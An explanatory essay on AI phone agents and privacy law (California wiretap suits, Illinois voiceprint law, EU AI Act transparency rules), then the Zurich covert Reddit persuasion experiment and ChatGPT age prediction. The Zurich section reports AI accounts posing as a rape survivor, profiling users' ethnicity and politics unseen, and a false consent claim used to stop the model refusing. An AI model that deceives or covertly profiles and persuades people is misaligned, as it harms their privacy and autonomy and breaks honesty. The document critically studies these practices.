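- Section 632 prohibits recording or eavesdropping on a confidential communication without everyone's consent. A call is not confidential if the people on it can reasonably expect that someone may overhear or record it.
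- Section 632.7 prohibits recording certain calls on mobile and cordless phones without everyone's consent.

The notice she heard probably weakens the second and third claims, because it told her to expect a recording and a court could treat staying on the line as consent. Section 631 is different because it concerns who learns the contents of the call while it is happening. A caller who accepts that Chipotle will record her has not obviously accepted that another company will listen. SoundHound's natural defence is that it was only the equipment Chipotle used to take the order, and so should not count as another company.

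### A restaurant's tool or an uninvited listener

California courts have argued about that defence for years. Judge Susan Illston of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reviewed the history in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the ruling closest to the Chipotle case.

Only someone outside a conversation can violate section 631. In *Rogers v. Ulrich* (1975), a man recorded his own phone call and later played it to other people. The court found no violation because each party to a conversation knows that the other is listening. In *Ribas v. Clark* (1985), a woman had someone listen in secretly while she spoke to her ex-husband, and the California Supreme Court allowed his claim against the listener.

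A software company on a call can resemble the tape recorder in the first case or the secret listener in the second. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), a judge took the first view of a company whose software let a website's owner replay visitors' clicks and keystrokes. The company stored the data for its client, and nobody alleged that it used the data itself. Two years later, in *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, another judge held that a vendor of similar software is a third party if it is capable of using the data for its own purposes, even if it doesn't. He reasoned that section 631 has a separate clause against using intercepted information, which would be redundant if plaintiffs had to prove use just to show that the vendor was a third party. The court in *Ribas* had also not asked what the secret listener meant to do with the information.

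In *Ambriz v. Google*, a judge applied the capability test to AI phone services. Google sold call-centre software to businesses including Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot. According to MediaPost's *Google Must Face Privacy Suit Over AI-Powered Assistant*, the plaintiffs alleged that the software transcribed and analysed customers' calls and suggested replies to staff. On 10 February 2025, the judge denied Google's request to dismiss the case. Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) explains that she followed the reasoning in *Javier*.

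The *Taylor* ruling came six months later. Eliza Taylor had called a Domino's in Delano, California, to place an order. An automated voice answered, "Thank you for calling Domino's. How can I help you today?" She gave her name, address and card number. She alleges that the voice was from ConverseNow, which handles calls for more than a thousand restaurants, and that its assistants give themselves names and claim to work at the branch. ConverseNow advertised that its system learned from millions of conversations a month.

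Judge Illston rejected all of ConverseNow's defences at this stage. She found that the company was more than an extension of Domino's because it used the calls to improve its own products. ConverseNow also argued that it was a party to the call because Domino's had routed the call to its servers. She answered that customers call Domino's and believe they are talking to Domino's. When ConverseNow claimed that nobody has a confidentiality interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms", she replied that Taylor had also given her card details and address.

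Her answer to the second argument is the most debatable. Taylor knew that something was listening, because it was talking to her. If a company other than Domino's operated it, she did not know that. This kind of wiretap is secret because the caller doesn't know who operates the agent. Under the reasoning in *Rogers*, a restaurant chain that built its own agent could avoid section 631 altogether. It could collect the same audio, train on it and say nothing about AI, although it would still need consent under section 632 to record confidential calls.

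The choice between the two tests also matters less than the dispute suggests. A vendor that trains its models on callers' conversations is a third party under *Javier*, and probably under *Graham* too, because it uses the data itself. The tests give different results when a vendor could use the data it holds but does not. Taken literally, the capability test would then cover almost any company that stores calls on its own servers, but judges have required more. In *Yockey v. Salesforce*, a judge who had adopted the capability test found a complaint inadequate in 2023 because it did not show that Salesforce could use the chats for anything except its client's service. He let the case proceed in 2024 after the plaintiffs added details of how Salesforce trained AI on the chats.

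This gives vendors a reason to give up any right to reuse calls, since a vendor that only passes data to its client has a much better defence. The restaurant also has a reason to insist that they do, because section 631 covers anyone who helps with a wiretap. Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) warns businesses about that risk. But such an agreement limits who benefits from the recordings without reducing how much the agent records.

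In November 2025 a federal court in southern California let a similar claim proceed against Invoca, whose AI turns recorded customer calls into reports and searchable transcripts. Holland & Knight (2026) reports in a separate alert that the court rejected Invoca's argument that it was just an extension of the company receiving the calls. In all these rulings the judges had to assume the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so none of them found that a company had broken the law. The rulings also come from federal trial courts, so a state judge in Alameda County may find them persuasive but does not have to follow them.

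### Notetakers and email assistants

The Chipotle caller at least heard a voice and a recording notice. The plaintiff in *Chamberlain v. Granola*, filed in federal court in northern California, alleges that she had neither. Granola makes an AI notetaker for meetings. Some rival products join a video call as a visible participant, but Granola transcribes the sound from its user's microphone and speakers live. Holland & Knight quote its website: "Other people in the room won't know it's there." The plaintiff has never been a Granola customer, but she says she was in a meeting with someone who was.

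Granola offers ways to notify the other participants, including a message in the meeting chat and a watermark on the video. The plaintiff says these are optional, so her privacy depended on whether a colleague had turned one on. She also alleges that on some subscription plans Granola uses anonymised meeting data to improve its models unless the customer opts out. A participant without an account has no opt-out setting.

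Federal wiretap law generally allows an interception if one party consents, and Granola's user presumably did. The plaintiff relies on an exception for interceptions made to commit a separate crime or civil wrong, and argues that Granola's alleged breaches of CIPA and other laws qualify. This looks like the weakest part of her case, because the alleged CIPA breach is largely the interception itself. Her CIPA claims don't depend on this exception. Against those claims, Granola can argue that it is a tape recorder its user switched on, as in *Rogers*, and the plaintiff can answer that tape recorders don't send material to their manufacturer for training. Bleicher and Landis report no ruling in this case either.

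*Thele v. Google* stalled at an earlier step. The plaintiffs alleged that Google had turned on its Gemini AI by default in Gmail, Chat and Meet, letting it read private communications without consent. In July 2026 a federal judge dismissed their complaint for lack of standing, which requires plaintiffs in federal court to have suffered a concrete injury. They had said that Gemini could access sensitive information, but had not identified any that it did access or explained how this had harmed them. They also could not seek an injunction, because they could turn the features off. They have since amended their complaint, so the case may continue.

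A vendor can therefore count as a third party under CIPA merely for being able to use data, but the *Thele* plaintiffs needed more than an AI's ability to read data to sue in federal court. The Chipotle caller avoids most of this difficulty. She alleges that SoundHound actually took her name and card details, and she sued in state court, where standing rules can be looser. Bleicher and Landis think this is probably why she left out a federal wiretap claim that her allegations might have supported.

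### The Illinois law on voiceprints

The wiretap law and these rulings do not depend on what a company does with the sound of a voice, but Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act regulates the collection of biometric identifiers such as voiceprints. A company must tell people in writing why it is collecting the identifier, obtain a written release, and get consent before sharing it.

On 4 August 2026, a group of customers sued Walmart under this law in federal court in Illinois. They allege that Walmart uses AI to make a voiceprint of everyone who calls its customer service line, so that it can recognise them later. They say they were told that the call and their voice "may be recorded for business purposes, including fraud prevention" (Robert, 2026, *Walmart faces lawsuit over alleged collection of customers’ voice prints*). They seek between $1,000 and $5,000 for each violation. Walmart's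 privacy policy says that it collects biometric information from people who contact it, in accordance with applicable law. Robert's report, published three days after the filing, covers only the complaint, and Walmart had not responded to a request for comment.

If the allegations are true, these callers knew less than HMRC's callers did, since HMRC described the voiceprint before taking one. A notice about recording doesn't tell people that software will turn the recording into an identifier. The written release is harder for a phone agent to obtain, because a spoken "yes" does not obviously satisfy the requirement. A company could text the caller a form, which would slow the call down but also give her time to decide outside the conversation.

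Restaurants have faced this claim before. In 2022 customers filed lawsuits in Illinois against chains including Applebee's, Red Lobster and Chipotle, alleging that the chains' automated phone ordering had collected voiceprints without consent (Top Class Actions, 2022).

The Illinois law is of limited use on a call like the one to the dental practice because it deals with identifiers. A transcript that mentions Tom's temperature is not a voiceprint, and a guess that his mother is anxious probably isn't one either, even if a model based it on the sound of her voice. An operator could therefore infer a great deal from a caller's voice without the written release, as long as it made no template that could recognise her.

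### Article 50 of the AI Act

If a restaurant in Frankfurt used the same kind of agent as Chipotle, the transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act would apply. Under the Act, SoundHound would normally be the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the restaurant would be the deployer, which uses it.

Three paragraphs matter for phone calls:

- Under Article 50(1), providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people are informed that they are dealing with an AI. There is an exception where this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, and another for certain uses in law enforcement.
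- Under Article 50(3), deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation systems must inform the people exposed to them. Another law enforcement exception applies.
- Under Article 50(5), people must receive this information clearly and distinguishably, at the latest at the time of the first interaction or exposure.

The details come from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). On 20 July 2026 the Commission approved the content of the guidelines as a draft. Its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) said that the Commission would formally adopt them once every language version was ready, and that they would apply only from then. By 5 November the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026)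 described them as adopted and offered them in 23 languages, every official EU language except Romanian. The page gives 20 July as the publication date and no later date for formal adoption, so it is unclear whether that step has happened. This makes little practical difference, because the duties in Article 50 apply anyway. The guidelines are not binding even after adoption, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

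The Commission interprets "interact" in Article 50(1) as an exchange in which a person can provide input and the system can respond. A phone agent that takes orders clearly fits. Systems that only collect data do not, and the Commission lists AI that transcribes customer calls for behavioural analysis as an example. Tools that help human staff answer customers also fall outside Article 50(1), since the customer deals with the human.

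The two legal systems therefore target different machines. Google's software in *Ambriz*, when it suggested replies to call-centre staff, would not have had to announce itself under Article 50(1). Granola's notetaker seems to fall outside that rule too, at least for the other people in the meeting, because it listens to them without answering. In California, both companies face wiretap claims because their software listened silently. In Europe, silent listening falls mainly under the GDPR, and the Stockholm ruling makes its notice rules fairly strict.

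### Saying it aloud

Providers of phone agents will find it hard to use the exception for obvious cases. The Commission wants it limited to situations where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with an AI, and a human-sounding voice counts against applying it. Providers must consider everyone who might foreseeably use the system, and they can't rely on the exception if those users include children, elderly people or people with disabilities who would find it less obvious. A restaurant or dental practice takes calls from all of these groups. Most of the public has heard of AI agents, but that doesn't mean they would recognise one on the phone.

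So the agent has to say that it is an AI. For phone calls, the Commission recommends an explicit spoken statement at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone may support the statement but can't replace it. The word "assistant" alone is too vague. A disclosure only in the terms and conditions does not count, and neither does an inaudible watermark in the synthetic voice, though a separate paragraph of Article 50 may require one for other reasons.

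One clear statement is usually enough. Longer calls may need reminders, especially after an interruption or when the agent changes role, and the Commission thinks reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings such as health advice or complaints handling. Providers must also design the agent to say it is an AI whenever somebody asks, or when the person seems confused about this. That would have helped the mother in the dental call, who worked it out from an oddly repeated phrase at second 20.

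The Commission adds that AI agents must disclose on whose behalf they are acting. The agent in Frankfurt would name the restaurant. This prevents some deception, but it doesn't obviously require the agent to name SoundHound, whose hidden involvement is the main complaint in the Chipotle case. That requirement would have to come from the GDPR's rules on telling people who receives their data.

Granola allegedly left notice to its customers as an optional setting, whereas Article 50(1) makes the provider responsible for it. The provider must ensure that people are informed consistently throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it, so an agent with disclosure switched off by default would be unlikely to comply. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. National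 market surveillance authorities enforce most of these rules, and anyone can complain to them.

### Mood and age

A restaurant that also wanted to estimate callers' emotions would be responsible, as the deployer, for giving them a second notice. The Act defines emotion recognition as identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. Biometric categorisation uses biometric data to assign people to categories, and the Commission gives age and gender as examples. The definition of biometric categorisation excludes a system that only supports another commercial service and is technically necessary for that service.

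The duty covers analysis both during and after the call. It would apply to Budapest Bank's overnight ranking of callers if the software used the sound of their voices, although the software might fall outside Article 50(1) because it never spoke to them. The Act also bans emotion recognition in the workplace, with narrow exceptions. That ban would have been a larger problem for the bank because it used the results to rate its staff.

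Under Article 50(3), however, the restaurant only has to say that the system is operating. It doesn't have to explain why, or tell the caller that the software has classified her as angry. The Commission leaves the explanation of purposes to data protection law. The definitions also depend on biometric data, so an agent that judged the caller's mood from a transcript would seem to fall outside them. SPARC's results on accent suggest that transcripts carry some of the information in the audio.

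### Four greetings compared

The greeting's wording shows how little the two systems overlap. In the table, the third greeting is the Commission's example and the last is invented.

| What the caller hears | Article 50(1) | A section 631 claim in California |
|---|---|---|
| "Thank you for calling Domino's. How can I help you today?" | Not enough, unless the voice is obviously artificial | Judge Illston let the claim proceed in *Taylor* |
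| The call "will be recorded" | Not enough, because it does not mention AI | The dispute in the Chipotle case |
| "This is an AI-powered assistant" | Probably enough for most calls, with the restaurant's name | Still open, because the vendor remains hidden |
| "You are talking to SoundHound's AI, which answers for Chipotle. SoundHound keeps calls to train its models" | Enough | The vendor's best evidence that a caller who stayed on the line consented |

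Only the fourth greeting comes near knowing engagement, since it tells the caller that she is dealing with an AI, who runs it and roughly what it keeps. It takes about eight seconds to say, and it also permits the most collection of the four. SoundHound could satisfy both sets of rules with it and then record the whole call, keep the audio for years and train on it. It could collect even more by lengthening the greeting.

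### What disclosure does not limit

According to the Commission, Article 50(1) is meant to let people make informed decisions about what an AI tells them and avoid relying on it too much. It was not written to reduce data collection. *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, likewise describes Article 50 as a requirement to be transparent about AI, not a restriction on it. The Commission also states that complying with Article 50 does not make a system lawful, and that separate duties to inform people under data protection law still apply.

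Disclosure may still reduce what an agent learns. A caller who knows she is talking to software may say less about her son's illness, or hang up and book online. But if she keeps talking, the agent also receives her accent, her pauses and the sound of the television behind her, which she can't easily withhold. Article 50 gives her no right to a human receptionist, so if the practice has none and she can't book online, she must carry on or go without the appointment.

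The limit has to come from a rule about collection. Under the GDPR, the *Mousse* test depends on what a service needs, and a restaurant needs the order, a name, and an address or payment if there is a delivery. To fill the order, it does not need to keep a recording of the customer's voice or train a supplier's models, even if it fully discloses both. California's Consumer Privacy Act also requires collection to be reasonably necessary and proportionate, but individuals can sue under that Act only over data breaches, which helps explain why callers' lawyers turn to the wiretap law.

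Article 50 also leaves a gap in timing. The Commission reads Article 50(5) as allowing disclosure at the start of the session, so on that reading an agent that starts its greeting at second 3 and says it is an AI by second 6 has met the deadline. In the dental call, the practice's system may by then have opened the family's records and sent several seconds of sound to a model. Article 50 does not require the system to delete any of this if the caller hangs up at second 7.

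Operators can close most of this gap by delaying transcription and lookups until the agent has said it is an AI. Article 50 does not require this order, but the Stockholm ruling is a good reason to follow it.

The duty to inform applies to each new person who interacts with the system, so if the mother passes the phone to her husband to settle a date, the agent should tell him too that it is an AI. This case is harder because the agent would have to compare voices to notice the change by itself, and doing that on every call collects more about every caller. Asking "Who am I speaking to now?" after a long pause would collect less, and the agent could repeat its disclosure at the same time.

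## Profiling people who did not know they faced an AI: the Zurich experiment on Reddit

An agent with internet access can learn about people from what they have written over the years, before it talks to them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts that argued with people on the discussion site Reddit. In one version, another model first inferred the age, ethnicity, politics and other traits of the person who had started the discussion from their old posts. These people did not know that they were arguing with software, or that it was using a profile of them.

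### From a post to a tailored reply

The team chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion there, others argue against it, and the poster awards a "delta" to any comment that makes them reconsider. The researchers describe their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, which they released without their names:

1. A model removed posts that nobody could answer without knowing about events after 2023.
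2. Software assigned each remaining post at random to one of three conditions: generic, personalised or community-aligned.
3. In the personalised condition only, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. A model wrote 16 possible replies, and another picked the best in a knockout tournament.
5. A researcher checked the reply for harmful content, and an account posted it after a delay of usually about 15 minutes.

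404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the profiling prompt. The researchers told the model to look for "implicit clues", such as regional slang and local sports teams for location, or non-English phrases for ethnicity. The model could name any city or country as the location, but had to pick the other traits from fixed lists. It could answer "unknown" for any of them. The researchers also falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data.

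The researchers presumably added that sentence because models sometimes refuse to guess people's traits, as several did in the HearSay tests on voices. In *Secret AI experiment on Reddit accused of ethical violations*, Coleman quotes Matt Hodgkinson of the Directory of Open Access Journals, who found it ironic that the team had to lie to the model. A model's refusal protects a stranger only if the operator is honest, because the model cannot check whether the stranger has consented.

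### Did the profile help?

The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* counts 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas. The researchers' analysis covers 478 of the 1,061 posts they had commented on, because they dropped every post that later disappeared from the forum.

| Condition | What the writing model had | Comments that earned a delta | 95% interval |
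|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and the inferred profile | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned | The post, plus training on comments that had won deltas | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The AI did much better than the average human commenter in every condition. Its success rate was 1.2 percentage points higher with the profile, or about one extra delta for every 80 people profiled. If the three conditions were about equal in size, each had roughly 160 posts, and the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 7 points worse to 9 points better. Reliably detecting a real gain of 1.2 points would take something like 15,000 posts per condition. So the experiment neither shows that the profile helped nor rules out a useful effect.

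Even the 1.2 points may be partly due to the identities that the AI accounts invented for themselves. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one account claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The Decoder suggests that the accounts used these identities in the personalised condition. If so, some of that condition's deltas came from lies about the writer, and profiling the reader had less effect than the 1.2 points suggest.

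Larger experiments also find small gains from personalization. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had models argue about politics with 76,977 people in Britain. Giving the models personal information, in some cases including nine demographic and political details, raised their persuasive effect by 0.43 percentage points on average, and by less than one point in every variant. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence raised it by 2.29 points. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, similarly found that the models' lead over championship debaters came mostly from producing more information faster.

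Other results are more favourable to profiling. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes an experiment in which ChatGPT messages matched to people's psychological profiles were generally more persuasive than unmatched ones. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) mentions that GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had its opponents' demographic details. Overall, though, a profile of five broad traits seems to add little to an already good argument.

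A generic reply persuades about as well as a personalized one, so under the necessity test from *Mousse*, the profile would be hard to justify for someone whose purpose is to persuade. The researchers instead wanted to measure whether profiling makes AI more persuasive, which requires profiling someone. But they could have profiled people who had agreed to it.

### The researchers' defence

The team contacted the forum's moderators only after it had finished collecting data. The moderators told the community in late April 2025 and complained to the university. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* reproduces a note in which the researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologised. They argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking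 the rule. In an email reported in *CMV subreddit infiltrated by bots for an unethical university experiment* (Bhaskar, 2025), they wrote that the benefits "substantially outweigh" the risks.

Before the experiment, the university's ethics committee called the project "exceptionally challenging". It advised the team to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. Afterwards the committee gave the principal investigator a formal warning, judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief lawyer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong" and announced formal legal demands. The researchers later issued a fuller apology and decided not to publish.

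The Zurich researchers' claim about feasibility has some merit, since people who know that a commenter is an AI may argue differently. It is weaker now because others have since found a way to test covert persuasion on people who at least know they are using a chatbot. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which argued against the participant's prior view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, it had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about one percentage point on a yes-or-no question. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

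Posters on r/ChangeMyView ask others to challenge them, so they resemble the people in Kalla's open conversation more than those whose chatbot slipped arguments in. Judging by Kalla's result, an AI that tried the same on people who had not asked for an argument would probably persuade far fewer than it did on Reddit.

The claim about benefits depends on what the study found. It was useful to learn that AI accounts could go unnoticed in a large forum for four months. The result on profiling, the part of the study that required reading people's histories, was too imprecise to be worth much. A reader of Retraction Watch suggested that researchers could keep the surprise by asking the forum's members in advance whether they would accept deceptive research of this general kind, without saying when it would happen. The reader guessed that most would refuse, and the moderators' reaction suggests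 that this is right.

### How a posting history gives someone away

People rarely write their age, income and ethnicity in one place, but they leave traces of them. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) gives an example of a commenter who cuts his own hair. He paid about 100 Swiss francs for clippers, complains about Zurich barbers' prices and jokes that a high income is no reason to waste money. The currency points to Switzerland, the barbers to Zurich, and the joke comes close to stating his income. (The comments are probably invented, since they carry dates from 2014 and mention covid.)

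A language model learns from its training text which remarks tend to go with which kinds of people. Weak clues add up quickly if they are independent. Suppose a forum has equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, and a certain remark is 1.5 times as likely to come from a Republican. One such remark raises the probability that its writer is a Republican from 50% to 60%. Five independent remarks like it raise the probability to about 88%, because the odds multiply to about 7.6 to one (1.5⁵). Real clues overlap, so the true gain is smaller.

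In 2023, Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in *Beyond Memorization* that a model could work out attributes such as location, income and education from someone's posts in a single pass. The models were much cheaper than a skilled investigator, though not necessarily better. In *GraphProfiler*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) re-ran this method with GPT-4o. It was right 88.7% of the time across eight attributes of invented users, and 92.1% of the time on age and sex for 208 real Reddit users. The scoring was fairly generous, since an age range counted as correct if it contained the true age.

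Khan and colleagues also built a profiler that traces each inference back to the posts behind it. For the real users, it typically cited only about 3% of their posts. There is no way to tell in advance which posts those are, so an agent has to read them all. Someone who wanted to hide a trait could delete or rewrite a few posts, but would first need their own profiler to identify them.

Political alignment is probably the trait that matters most in a forum for debate. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) took about 2,000 active members of two partisan Reddit forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats, and up to 100 recent comments from each. GPT-4o guessed each person's side separately from their comments in each forum and rated its confidence, and the researchers then combined only the most confident guesses. On comments outside politics,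 the separate guesses had an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false ones) of 0.61, where random guessing gets 0.5. The combined guesses reached 0.80, only slightly below the 0.83 for explicitly political comments. Comments about religion, science or health revealed more about people's politics than comments about sport or fashion.

Lee's conditions were favourable, because the subjects were popular among fellow partisans and the model had only two answers to choose from. The Zurich profiler also had to recognise centrists. Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences*, got much poorer results from a broader group of 1,000 Americans whose traits they knew from a survey. Their models saw one post at a time, on average 92 characters long. GPT-4o Mini and Gemini refused most of the time. Claude answered, and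 was right about race for 79% of posts, but 79% of the users were white. It recognised 96% of the white users and 17% of the Black ones. It scored 69% on gender and 35% on ideology, where always giving the most common answer would score 54% and 31%.

The two sets of results are compatible, since a hundred posts hold far more clues than one short post. They suggest that the profiles in the Zurich experiment were often right about politics and gender but may have been little better on ethnicity than assuming that everyone was white. The researchers' abstract contains no accuracy figures. Mistakes might explain why the profile helped so little. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), on appeals for donations, reports that messages tailored to the wrong kind of person did consistently worse than generic ones, so bad guesses could have cancelled out the benefit of good ones.

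### Is a guess about politics special category data?

The University of Zurich is outside the EU and is covered by Zurich's own data protection law. The GDPR can still apply to organisations elsewhere that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU, and some of the posters presumably lived there. The GDPR also has the most developed rules on inferred data.

Age, gender and location are ordinary personal data, but ethnic origin and political opinions are special categories under Article 9. The main ruling on deducing such traits is C-184/20, which the Court of Justice decided on 1 August 2022. The case concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published parts of the declarations online, including the names of spouses and partners. Although a name is not sensitive in itself, a reader can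 often deduce someone's sexual orientation from a partner's name, and the Court held that publishing data that indirectly reveal sexual orientation counts as processing special category data.

The Court has since held, in its 2023 Meta ruling, that the ban applies whether or not the revealed information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In an October 2024 case about medicines ordered online (C-21/23), it ruled that order data counts as health data even if the customer is only probably the person who will take the medicine. A profiler's guess that a poster is Latino or progressive therefore seems to fall under Article 9 even when it is wrong.

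Read literally, this covers almost everything. If remarks about health or science reveal politics four times out of five, then a plain archive of Reddit comments might be special category data, and anyone running a forum would need an exception under Article 9. Courts will have to limit this reading, perhaps to controllers that draw the inference themselves or make it easy for others to do so. Almost any such limit would still leave the Zurich team covered, because the team explicitly prompted for ethnicity and political orientation.

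### The argument from public data

The profiling could be defended on the grounds that the posts were public. Article 9 of the GDPR has an exception for data that a person has "manifestly made public", and anyone can open a Reddit user's page and read their old comments, as many people do before replying.

The exception fits the post itself. Somebody who writes on r/ChangeMyView that teachers in scarce subjects should earn more has deliberately made a political opinion public, and an AI that reads the post to write a reply needs no further exception. The exception probably also fits an old comment in which the poster states her ethnicity outright. It is a poor fit for anything deduced from her slang or her favourite team, because the Court in the Meta ruling required a clear, affirmative choice to make the data accessible to the general public, and a person cannot choose to publish something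 that she does not know her words reveal. The prompt instructed the model to look for this sort of information, which it called "implicit clues".

Max Schrems's second case against Meta (C-446/21, October 2024) suggests that the Court would not treat her as having published a trait just because she published clues to it. Schrems had mentioned his homosexuality at a public event. The Court accepted that he might have made that fact public, but held that this did not allow Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation, gathered elsewhere, to target advertising at him. If stating a trait openly does not permit the use of other data that point to it, leaving clues to an unstated trait should permit even less.

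Even where the exception applies, it lifts only the ban in Article 9. The controller still needs a legal basis under Article 6 and may process only what is necessary. Article 9 has a separate exception for research, but it depends on EU or national law and on safeguards for the people involved. If researchers take posts from a website and Article 14 applies, they can withhold individual notice where it would seriously impair the research, provided that they protect people in other ways, for example by publishing the information. Stockholm's transport company had no such option under Article 13. The Article 14 exception is the best legal argument for the secrecy of the experiment, though it would excuse only hiding the profile, not inventing a rape survivor.

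A Reddit user name gives less protection than it used to. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) took 338 Hacker News users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an AI agent with web search a summary of each person. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, for one to four dollars per person. People who link to their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than most. Still, the result makes it harder to treat a history of pseudonymous comments as anonymous, which matters because the GDPR covers anyone who is identifiable.

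Lermen and colleagues argue that this ends "practical obscurity", the protection people had because connecting scattered posts took too much work. The posts were always public, but in terms of Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, the forum's norms were based on readers skimming a few of them. Members of r/ChangeMyView might expect an opponent to check their history for contradictions, but hardly to go through 100 comments and compile a profile that includes their ethnicity.

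The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to give researchers data, but objected because this team had not asked and had manipulated members instead of only observing them. Observation can upset people too. *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*, a Retraction Watch article, describes a paper based on Reddit posts that its authors withdrew after complaints from the community they had studied. But the moderators' distinction matches what changed in the personalised condition, where the team used a profile in a conversation with the person it described, who did not know she was talking to an AI.

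A poster who wanted to see her profile or have it deleted would have had trouble finding out whom to ask. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said that the researchers were responsible and that the lead researcher had left before the experiment began. It declined to name the researchers, citing their privacy. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling but had not opened a formal investigation, and first had to work out whether to investigate the university or individuals.

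## Inference meant to protect: age prediction in ChatGPT

People who use OpenAI's ChatGPT know they are dealing with an AI and can easily find out who runs it, but many probably do not know that OpenAI also estimates whether they are under 18. OpenAI uses the estimate to give teenagers a more cautious service, whereas the Zurich team profiled strangers to change their minds. This is the hardest case for strict data minimisation, because some children would get the adult version if the company never guessed anyone's age.

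### Signals, flags and appeals

OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (20 January 2026) that it was introducing age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans, with the EU to follow within weeks. A model looks at how long an account has existed, when its owner is usually active, how usage changes over time and what age the owner has stated. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics a user talks about. The prediction can override the date of birth given at sign-up. OpenAI also updates the prediction, so an account can move to the teen version after months on the adult one.

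A flagged account stays open, and its owner gets an email and a prompt to verify their age. On flagged accounts, ChatGPT limits graphic violence, risky viral challenges, sexual, romantic or violent role play, and content that promotes extreme dieting, and it shows no advertisements. Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has put flagged users in a package that adds study tools, break reminders and more controls for parents, as described in its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) reported in November that ChatGPT will also stop giving teenagers practical details about weapons, even when they show no sign of violent intent.

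An adult mistakenly flagged as a minor can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks ages. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government identity document or both, and deletes them within seven days. OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the images, and it stops predicting that person's age. Biometric Update's *For ChatGPT, OpenAI rolls out age inference system similar to YouTube's* criticised OpenAI for calling this step fast and simple without plainly labelling it as biometric.

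The same check is the main way to opt out of age prediction. A user who doesn't want her age guessed from her habits can show her face or passport to another company instead. She can also object by email, an option Budapest Bank's callers did not have. In some places the law requires a check anyway, and OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?* gives Italy as an example.

### How often the guess is wrong

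OpenAI's pages on the system give no error rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the system at times took about 12% of minors for adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 each week, that would put 12 million teenagers on the adult version. The article doesn't say how often the system took adults for minors, but TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who saw appealing as an invasion of their privacy.

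The opposite mistake can be common even when a classifier is good. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 users are minors, and the classifier is right 90% of the time for both minors and adults.

| | Flagged as under 18 | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Adults | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the flagged users are adults, because 10% of the adults is as many people as 90% of the minors. If minors were rarer, a larger share of the flags would be wrong, as with the detector for callers in crisis.

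The real share of minors may be close to the one in the table. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens*, a test published in October 2026 by an American non-profit that rates media for children, reports that ChatGPT has over a billion weekly users. If about 900 million of them are adults, each percentage point of adults misclassified as minors would put nine million people in teen mode.

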